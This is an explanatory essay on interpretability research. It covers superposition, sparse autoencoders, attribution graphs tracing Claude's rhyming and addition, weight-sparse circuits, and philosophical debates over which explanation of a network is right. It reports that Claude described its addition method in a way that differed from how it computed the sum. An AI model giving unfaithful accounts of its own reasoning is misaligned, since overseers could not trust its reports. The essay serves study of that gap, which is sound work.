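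In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect theories of training to become like physics, and they compare interpretability to biology. But parts of training remain unexplained even for a task as simple as modular addition. For example, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the last layer usually forms a visible circle before the embeddings settle into theirs. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and no embedding table learns every possible frequency, but that adding a trainable embedding table or another hidden layer reduces this to a handful. They showed that a handful is enough, but they didn't know why training stops at that number.

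## What has been explained in large language models

Nanda and colleagues could test their account of modular addition on every possible pair of numbers because the task has an exact definition. Most of the tasks a language model performs, such as writing a good poem, have no exact definition. Its training objective, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), is exact, but it covers poems, recipes and tax advice alike. Researchers therefore have to pick one capacity, such as rhyming, and decide for themselves which inputs call for it.

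The parts of a language model are also harder to identify. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, whereas single units in CLIP, the network that misclassified an apple because of a label stuck on it, had roles that people could recognise. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes these "polysemantic" units as a major challenge to explaining a network by its components.

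### Storing more features than there are units

A likely cause is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature across several of them. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is about rabbits, tax law or comets. It could use this code:

| Topic | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 1 | 0 |
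| Tax law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Comets | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit checks for a topic by multiplying the two recorded numbers by that topic's own two numbers, adding the products and applying the ReLU rule. If the text is about rabbits, the check for rabbits gives 1. The checks for tax law and comets give −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The network can therefore track three topics with two numbers. But the first number changes for all three, so someone who studied it alone would find a unit that responds to rabbits, tax law and comets.

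The code becomes less accurate when topics occur together. For a text about the taxation of rabbits, the recorded numbers are 0.5 and 0.87, and the check for each topic gives 0.5 instead of 1. If a text involves all three topics, the numbers cancel to zero. Superposition works well only when few features are active at once, which is usually true of language, since most texts have nothing to do with rabbits, tax law or comets.

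Researchers have only the recorded numbers for many texts, not the table, so they look for a set of directions that could produce those numbers with few directions active at a time. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns a layer's activity into a much longer list of feature activations and then rebuilds the activity from that list. Its loss is the rebuilding error plus a penalty for active features, so it learns to describe each input with few of them. People then read the texts on which a feature is most active and label it.

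A sparse autoencoder shows what a layer contains, but not how the layer computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear rule, so circuits built from these features can become too large to study. In 2024 they explored an alternative, the transcoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input through sparse features. Researchers can replace the layer with a transcoder and follow the connections from one feature to the next.

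### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to study the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

They begin by building a replacement model. In a transformer, attention layers alternate with ordinary layers of hidden units. The researchers trained 30 million features to reproduce the outputs of Claude's hidden layers. Each feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The attention layers stay as they were. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

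Matching the original model's output half the time is not enough for studying a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. These error terms guarantee that the output matches exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

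In the corrected version, the total input to each feature is a plain sum, and the researchers draw these sums as an attribution graph. Each arrow is one term of a sum, and its strength is the activation of the source multiplied by a weight. In network A with both inputs on, the arrow from h1 to the output would have a strength of 2 × 1 = 2 and the arrow from h2 a strength of 1 × −2 = −2, which add up to the output of 0. A graph for even a short prompt to a language model can have millions of arrows. The researchers therefore remove the nodes that contribute least, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand.

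The graph is a hypothesis about Claude because it describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph has an arrow from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". That would be surprising if Claude had only memorised the sentence about Dallas. The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

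### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to find out how Claude rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Claude began the second line of a rhyming poem. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. Because Claude produces one token at a time, the researchers had expected it to improvise and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

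When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". Changing these features had an effect only at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like", and suppressing the "rabbit" features led to different wording that suited "habit". When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other randomly chosen poems, Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One line written with "rabbit" active ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the features carry some of the word's meaning as well as its sound.

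This is an analysis of the kind Cummins described. It breaks the capacity to write a couplet into finding words that rhyme, keeping one of them available, and writing a line that leads to it. The experiments support each step. Nobody could have learned this from the finished poem, because an improviser might have written the same one. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may sometimes improvise, or the 30 million features may not include ones for the words it had planned. The graphs don't show which.

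### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. In the first, which estimates the size of the sum, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which computes the last digit, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums that end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

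The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A network needs a step like this for much the same reason that network A needs a hidden layer. A single unit that receives a separate signal for each number, and switches on when its total input is positive, cannot detect a sum of exactly 5. Suppose it switched on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four signals are involved. At least one of the last two totals must then be positive, so the unit would also switch on for a sum of 4 or 6.

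To test the two paths, the researchers reversed the activity of the features for a last digit of 6. Claude then answered 98, which kept the rough size of the original answer but had the last digit of 9 + 9. This fits the account, but reversing the features for 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of such patterns.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features for rough sizes and last digits as before. They propose that Claude learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, while training to lower the loss shaped how it adds. A model's account of its own method is itself an output, so researchers have to check it against the internals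 like any other hypothesis.

The feature for "6 and 9" is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of citations, Claude had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", Claude's prediction changed to 1998. A researcher who had studied only citations might have concluded that the feature was for dating journals, just as someone who studied a chip running only Donkey Kong might have concluded that one of its transistors was specific to that game.

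Addition is an unusually easy case, because researchers can plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that several of the labels they had given features after reading examples of text were wrong. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 and 9" to be one for answers that end in 5. They expect such mistakes to be much worse for features involved in refusing a request, because nobody can plot those features' activity for every possible input.

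### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph concerns one token of one answer, and they published the cases that worked. They say that even these capture only a small fraction of Claude's mechanisms, so the estimate doesn't mean that they have explained a quarter of the model.

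Part of the gap is reconstruction error. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features' normalised error was 21.7%, where 0 would be a perfect copy, with an average of 235 features active per token. Error terms make up the difference in a graph, but they have no labels and no incoming arrows. In one test, Claude refused a request for malicious software that was written in scrambled spelling. The researchers couldn't trace why it refused, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

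The method also treats attention as given and doesn't explain it. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how Claude found the right earlier word. Smaller transformers do this with attention heads that attend to the word that followed the last "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude picks answer B to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces its choice to the letter B and not to what made B the correct answer.

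Even the features that researchers do find may be narrower than the ones they want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which "during" comes next. Features in larger sets tended to be even more specific.

The choice of transcoder also affects the explanation. For a prompt that matches Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with a missing country, transcoders that each replace one layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A transcoder whose features reach across layers reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other in the longer one. If this also happens in Claude, the shorter graph is less accurate.

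Across pairs of features, the influence of one on the other in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second of removing the first. Predictions were reasonably good for the layers just after a change but much worse for later layers. This is stronger evidence for short stretches of a graph than for a long chain from question to answer.

### Training networks to be easier to read

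In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a feature across many units. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted code equally well.

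One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early unit detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The network still did the task when the researchers froze everything else at its average activity. Across the tasks, removing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance.

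Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, a nested list of 10 tokens with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, and a flat list of 10 tokens with one has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the network should mistake it for a flat list. When tested on long lists, the network did make this mistake, as did dense networks of similar ability.

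Anyone who thought of running the network on long lists could have discovered the mistake, and the circuit gave the researchers a reason to try them.

These explanations are much more complete than an attribution graph, but sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. Making a network of a given size sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. The researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they say it will be infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They chose three circuits because they looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since reported that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such networks can be interpreted individually, far more than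 in dense networks.

An explanation of a sparse network might not hold for a dense one, because different structures can carry out the same function. Both kinds of network make the same mistake with long lists, which is some evidence that the explanation does hold. OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse networks together with translators that convert the sparse networks' activity into the activity of an existing dense network. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The researchers call these results preliminary.

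### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues began with a function described by global workspace theory and looked for network activity with a similar role, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness, and a small shared workspace makes a few of their results available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

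The Jacobian lens, named after the table of slopes it uses, calculates how a small change in activity at each layer would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, either immediately or later. Averaging the results over a thousand texts gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Activity in that direction makes the model more disposed to produce the token. The J-space consists of all activity that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

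In one experiment, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, Claude said it had thought of rugby. They repeated this with other categories, splitting the model's full representation of each item into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. Swapping the token directions alone did so in 88%.

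The researchers chose these directions for their effect on what the model says, so that effect is less surprising than how little the other 93% matters for a report. The lens also picks up steps that the model doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When Claude was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens picked out "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

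Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the lens works outside Anthropic's systems. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space has several functions of the brain's global workspace but only some of its architecture, and they take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, comment on the work from the perspective of workspace theory. Their questions influenced Gurnee and colleagues' paper while it was still being revised.

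Much of a model's ability lies outside the J-space. When Claude had to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it produced one, but the lens never showed the word "adjective". When Claude had to name the part of speech instead, the lens showed "adjective" at three places in the same passage. In the first case Claude used a grammatical distinction that a researcher relying on the lens would have missed. It did so without having the distinction's name ready, much as English speakers follow the rule about "he" and the missionary without being able to state it.

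### The objection from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that research of this kind wrongly assumes trained networks can be reduced to simple mechanisms. They think this can't be done because the networks are complex systems, with countless weak connections between huge numbers of parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

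They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably have been far smaller. This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against functional analysis, which explains one capacity at a time. A paragraph is enough to explain how the heart pumps blood, even though it can't cover all of human physiology.

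Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation describes the usual case and leaves out rare ones, which are often the dangerous ones. Lindsey and colleagues largely agree, warning that their own method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety. But the bracket circuit revealed a rare failure, which its discoverers then confirmed. Whether an explanation reveals exceptions seems to depend on how complete it is, and the explanation of the bracket circuit was nearly complete.

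Hendrycks and Hiscott also report that Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. In one test, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. People had hoped to use the features for this sort of task, and the result suggests that the features miss some of what the network represents. It doesn't prove that they are wrong, because a description can be accurate without being the best detector.

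Other items on their list show how easily a label can mislead. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds when researchers used a different collection of texts. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

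Sparse dictionaries, like saliency maps, need to be checked against a network with random weights. Such a network still reacts differently to different words, so a dictionary trained on its activity could easily contain a sensible-looking feature for "rabbit". A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything. The rhyming experiment is stronger evidence, because changing the feature changed the poem. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent", but they don't discuss the attribution graphs, which had come out two months earlier.

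Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, using representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. This differs less from the work at Anthropic than they suggest, since the features in an attribution graph are also patterns across many neurons. The graphs also describe how the patterns affect each other. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. But biologists can explain what kidneys do even though people can manage without one of them.

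Many researchers accept that models are complex. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare them to living organisms, whose mechanisms also arose without anyone designing them. Lindsey and colleagues call the models' massive complexity their most consistent finding. Biologists have explained a great deal about organisms by finding mechanisms, but they have worked organ by organ and have never finished. If the comparison holds, researchers can expect to explain many capacities well without ever explaining the whole model.

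Researchers have so far partly explained selected answers from large models, and almost completely explained how small models built to be readable do a few simple tasks. No one has explained a large language model as a whole. OpenAI's researchers suggest the more limited goal of explaining a model's behaviour only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. They also admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The bracket circuit doesn't rule this out, because counting brackets is a task with a simple description.

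## How to tell whether an explanation of a network is the right one

Even when a simple description fits a network's behaviour, another description may fit it just as well. Philosophers have long worried about the extreme case, in which every description fits.

In the 1960s Putnam helped popularise the idea that a physical system runs a program if we can map its states onto the program's states and they follow each other in the right order. By 1988 he was arguing that this account is trivial. Suppose a traffic light's program goes from green to amber to red. A rock lying in the sun gets slightly warmer every minute. We can call its state at noon "green", its state a minute later "amber" and the one after that "red". On this account, the rock runs the traffic light's program, and with a different mapping it runs any other program of that length. Searle made a similar argument about a wall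 in 1992.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also hold for states that did not occur. If a pedestrian had pressed the button at noon, the traffic light would have changed early, but the rock would have gone on warming as before. He also required different parts of the program's state to correspond to different parts of the system, with matching causal relations between them, and an ordinary rock fails this requirement too.

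### Changing a network and its explanation together

Interpretability researchers use a precise version of Chalmers's requirement, called causal abstraction. We change an internal value of a network, let the network finish running, and translate the result into the terms of an algorithm. Alternatively, we translate the change first and make it in the algorithm. If both procedures always give the same result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

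τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here L is the network, i is a change to it, H is the algorithm, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's.

Researchers often take the new value from another run of the same network, which is called an interchange intervention. For example, network A's output is h1 − 2h2. When both inputs are on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. When only x1 is on, h2 is 0. If we run the network with both inputs on but replace h2 with its value from the other run, the output is 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.

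One explanation is that h2 detects when both inputs are on, and that the network subtracts twice this signal from the number of inputs that are on. This "both" account correctly predicts an output of 2. Another explanation is that h2 stands for x2, and that the network then checks whether exactly one of x1 and h2 is on. This "x2" account wrongly predicts an output of 1, because x1 is on and the stored x2 is off.

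| Main input (x1, x2) | Input that supplies h2 | Output | "Both" account predicts | "x2" account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any of the four inputs can supply h2 for any of the four main inputs, so there are 16 combinations. The "both" account is right about all 16 and the "x2" account is right about six. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, strictly speaking, an algorithm either is a causal abstraction of a network or is not. In practice, researchers usually report the share of correct predictions, which is 100% for the "both" account and about 38% for the "x2" account.

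These scores depend on how we translate the output. Suppose y controls a lamp that lights whenever y is above 0.25. Outputs of 1 and 2 now both mean "lit", so the "x2" account passes the test it failed above, and its score rises to 9 out of 16. The "both" account still gets everything right.

Interchange interventions can't distinguish between describing h2 as whether both inputs are on and describing it as the amount by which their sum exceeds one, because h2 is always 0 or 1 for the four permitted inputs. To separate the two descriptions, we would have to set h2 to something like 0.5, a value it never takes when each input is either on or off.

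### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests of this kind single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three units each, it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as "both" or "at least one", that was consistent with its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 sets of labels that worked, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

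They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units whose responses to interchange interventions match it. They tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto it.

Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

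Some of these explanations hardly differ. In one example, an explanation labels one unit "not both" and another "at least one", while a rival explanation labels the same units "both" and "neither". These are opposite names for the same signals. In another case, two explanations are the same for every hidden unit and differ only in what the output unit would do if both of its input signals were off, which doesn't happen for any of the four inputs.

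Network A has the same ambiguity. If h1 signals "at least one" and h2 signals "both", the output unit might check that h1 is on and h2 is off, or that exactly one of them is on. These descriptions differ only when h2 is on and h1 is off, which never happens unless we intervene. If we set h1 to 0 and h2 to 1, the output is −2 and the lamp stays off, which only the first description predicts. Chalmers's demand that a mapping hold for states that didn't occur would therefore eliminate some of the 45,000 explanations.

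Other explanations differ in ways that matter. Suppose we build a network C from the hidden units of both A and B, the two networks that compute XOR in different ways, and halve all their output weights:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h4 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = ½h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

When exactly one input is on, A's units and B's units each contribute 0.5, and y is 1. Otherwise y is 0. If we delete either A's units or B's units, y is 0.5 or 0, and the lamp still lights at the right times. A researcher could therefore find either a circuit that counts inputs and cancels the count when it reaches two, or a circuit that compares the inputs with each other, and both would pass the deletion test.

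Neither circuit is a complete explanation of C. When only x1 is on, we can set h1 to 0, its value when both inputs are off. Someone who has found only A's half would expect the lamp to go out because the signal for "at least one" is now off, but it stays lit because h3 still contributes 0.5. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that would reveal the omission. It requires an explanation to account for all the network's states and justify leaving out any part. That seems right, but it can't remove all the ambiguity, since the algorithms behind the 159 mappings had already passed every interchange test.

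### When the mapping does the work

Chalmers's reply rules out mapping programs onto rocks, but the mapping can still be too flexible. Earlier examples assigned each variable of the algorithm to a single unit. Researchers usually allow a variable to be spread across many units, because features in trained networks often are. They therefore express a layer's activity in new coordinates, change one coordinate, and convert the result back into activations.

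Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if these coordinates can be any reversible function of the activations, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs it. Their theorem assumes that the network performs the task correctly and is large enough to fit the algorithm, that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, and that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to any output.

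Network C shows how this can happen. Its hidden layer has a different pattern for each input:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we say that the hidden layer just stores x1 and x2, and that the output unit then computes XOR. This must be wrong, because a single output unit cannot compute XOR from x1 and x2, so the hidden layer must do the part that the output unit can't. Yet the explanation passes every test if the mapping is free enough. For example, we can start with both inputs on and "switch off the stored x2" by replacing the bottom row of the table with the row above it. The output becomes 1, as predicted. Any network that computes XOR would pass these tests, because they only replace the hidden layer's activity with what it would have been for another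 input.

This trick fails only on Network A. Its hidden values are the same whether only x1 or only x2 is on, so no mapping can recover x2 from them. Such information loss is less likely to block the trick in large models, because Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all the information about its input.

The researchers' experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that can't do the task. They gave language models sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. The algorithm records whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then names the other person. The mapping was itself a neural network, trained to make the model's answers agree with the algorithm's. The mapping achieved a perfect score even on models with random weights.

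A model with random weights has no algorithm for finding recipients, so the mapping must have supplied one. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's argument, since it holds even when causes and effects must match. As with sparse autoencoders, testing the method on random weights helps check whether it has found anything that training put there.

### Restricting the mapping

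The obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings. Many researchers allow only linear ones, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. For example, the count in the extended version of network A is 2u − v.

There is some evidence for this choice. When Sutter and colleagues used linear mappings on a language model with 410 million parameters, the match with the algorithm improved roughly as the model learned the task. With their most complex mapping, the match was nearly perfect from the start of training. We would expect the linear result if the model gradually learned the algorithm, though Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formalize this intuition. The linear mapping's score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the mapping may have been doing some of the task itself.

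But some networks don't store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction of activity and its place in the sequence as the size of that activity. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but a researcher who searches only with linear mappings could easily miss one. Restricting the search to linear mappings assumes that networks store information linearly, so it can't also test that assumption.

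Restricting the mapping also doesn't narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues found their thousands of labelled circuits even though they assigned each logic gate to a single unit, which is stricter than allowing any weighted sum. Requiring a simple mapping can keep researchers from finding an algorithm in a network that has none, but it doesn't determine which of several simple accounts they should accept.

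### Requiring success on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues' complex mapping scored low when they trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. It had apparently memorised how to adjust the model's activity for the names in the training sentences. A mapping that had found the variable the model uses to track the giver should have worked for any name.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their account of explanation. One of their examples is a puzzle with two pictures of shapes and two of faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements. But a circuit could also work out the answer directly from all four pictures, and separately record whether the shapes match without ever using that record.

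A clever enough mapping can still match this circuit to the natural algorithm. If the record shows that the shapes match and the final answer is no, for example, the faces must differ. The mapping can therefore reconstruct the result of a face comparison that the circuit never performs. Changing that result is awkward, because the researcher sometimes has to replace the rule that part of the circuit follows instead of just changing a value.

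Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, because the mapping shows how to control the circuit in terms of matching shapes and faces. They suggest that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is partly good news, since it guarantees that such controls exist. But they think we usually want an explanation to predict cases we haven't seen. If a child solves the puzzle by judging each pair separately, we can expect her to still solve it when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, but we have no reason to expect this of the circuit that goes straight to the answer.

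Testing a mapping on new inputs is the best of the replies, because it rules out mappings that have only memorised the right changes and doesn't assume that networks are linear. But it can't help when there are no new inputs. A staircase lamp with two ordinary switches has only four possible inputs, and Méloux and colleagues tested all of them.

Somebody has to choose which new inputs matter. If dimmers replace the switches, for example, the account that h2 measures an excess predicts outputs that the "both" account doesn't specify. But an electrician who will never install a dimmer has no reason to prefer either account. Language tasks are more open-ended. A researcher who wants to know how a model finds the recipient of a gift has to decide whether to include sentences with three people, sentences in French, and sentences in which somebody lies about who gave what to whom.

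### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want interpretability researchers to judge explanations by the standards scientists use to make that choice. They begin with two published explanations of the same model, from 2023 and 2024, that both seem valid but propose incompatible mechanisms. They recommend comparing such explanations by several "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. For instance, a good explanation should predict data that its author hadn't seen and connect facts that would otherwise seem unrelated.

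The right explanation should also be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by, roughly, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data minus a measure of its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. Sparse autoencoders can do badly by this standard because some of their features have little effect on a model's output, so researchers could change them without making the explanation noticeably worse.

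Simplicity is the most familiar virtue of an explanation. We can measure it by the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 features describes a model's activity using three of them, and another with a million features describes the same activity using two. The larger one is simpler if we count active features, but its description is longer. It takes about 10 bits to pick out one feature from 1,000 and about 20 to pick out one from a million, so the smaller autoencoder's description needs about 30 bits and the larger one's about 40, ignoring how strongly each feature is active.

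Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length gives a principled way to choose the number of features and makes the explanation unique. This is the clearest case of an explanatory virtue, here simplicity, singling out one explanation. But the explanation is unique only if we already accept that features are sparse and linear, and that description length is the right measure. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the matter in general. They ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

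Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Researchers could run the network that adds modulo 113 on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the algorithm. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof that covers many pairs at once, while the minimum proved from a wrong one would probably be well below the network's actual accuracy.

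The method can expose a bad explanation without relying on anyone's judgment of whether it sounds plausible. But a proof with a tighter guarantee may take longer, so researchers have to decide how much computation an extra percentage point is worth. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

### Whether there has to be a single answer

Each of these replies rules out some bad explanations and requires a researcher to choose something, such as a type of mapping, a set of new inputs or a measure of simplicity. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on a person's existing concepts and goals. Guaranteeing that a system is safe, for example, requires more precision than nudging its behaviour. But they also argue that each model has one ideal explanation, in terms of the structures it learned, which all other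 explanations approximate to some degree.

Cummins's account requires less. A part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity, so h2 can have different functions in different analyses. Physicists are used to something similar since, as Méloux and colleagues point out, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. If two accounts of a network agree about the effects of every possible change to it, we lose little by keeping both.

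That doesn't make every case of multiple explanations acceptable. Someone who wanted to stop network C from computing XOR, but had found only the half that comes from A, might delete h1 and h2. The lamp would work exactly as before. Her explanation was correct about the units it mentioned, but she was wrong to assume that nothing else in the network computed XOR. Anyone who tries to remove a dangerous ability from a language model could make the same mistake.

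Being able to control a network isn't always enough to show that an explanation is right either. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute over whether interventions can activate "dormant pathways". Suppose a unit has a strong connection to the output but stays at 0 for every normal input. A researcher can change the output predictably by setting the unit to 1, even though the unit plays no part in how the network ordinarily gets its answers. Defenders of the method reply that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. That may satisfy an engineer who only wants to control the network. In Cummins's sense, though, the unit has no function in the network's ordinary performance, because it contributes nothing to that performance.

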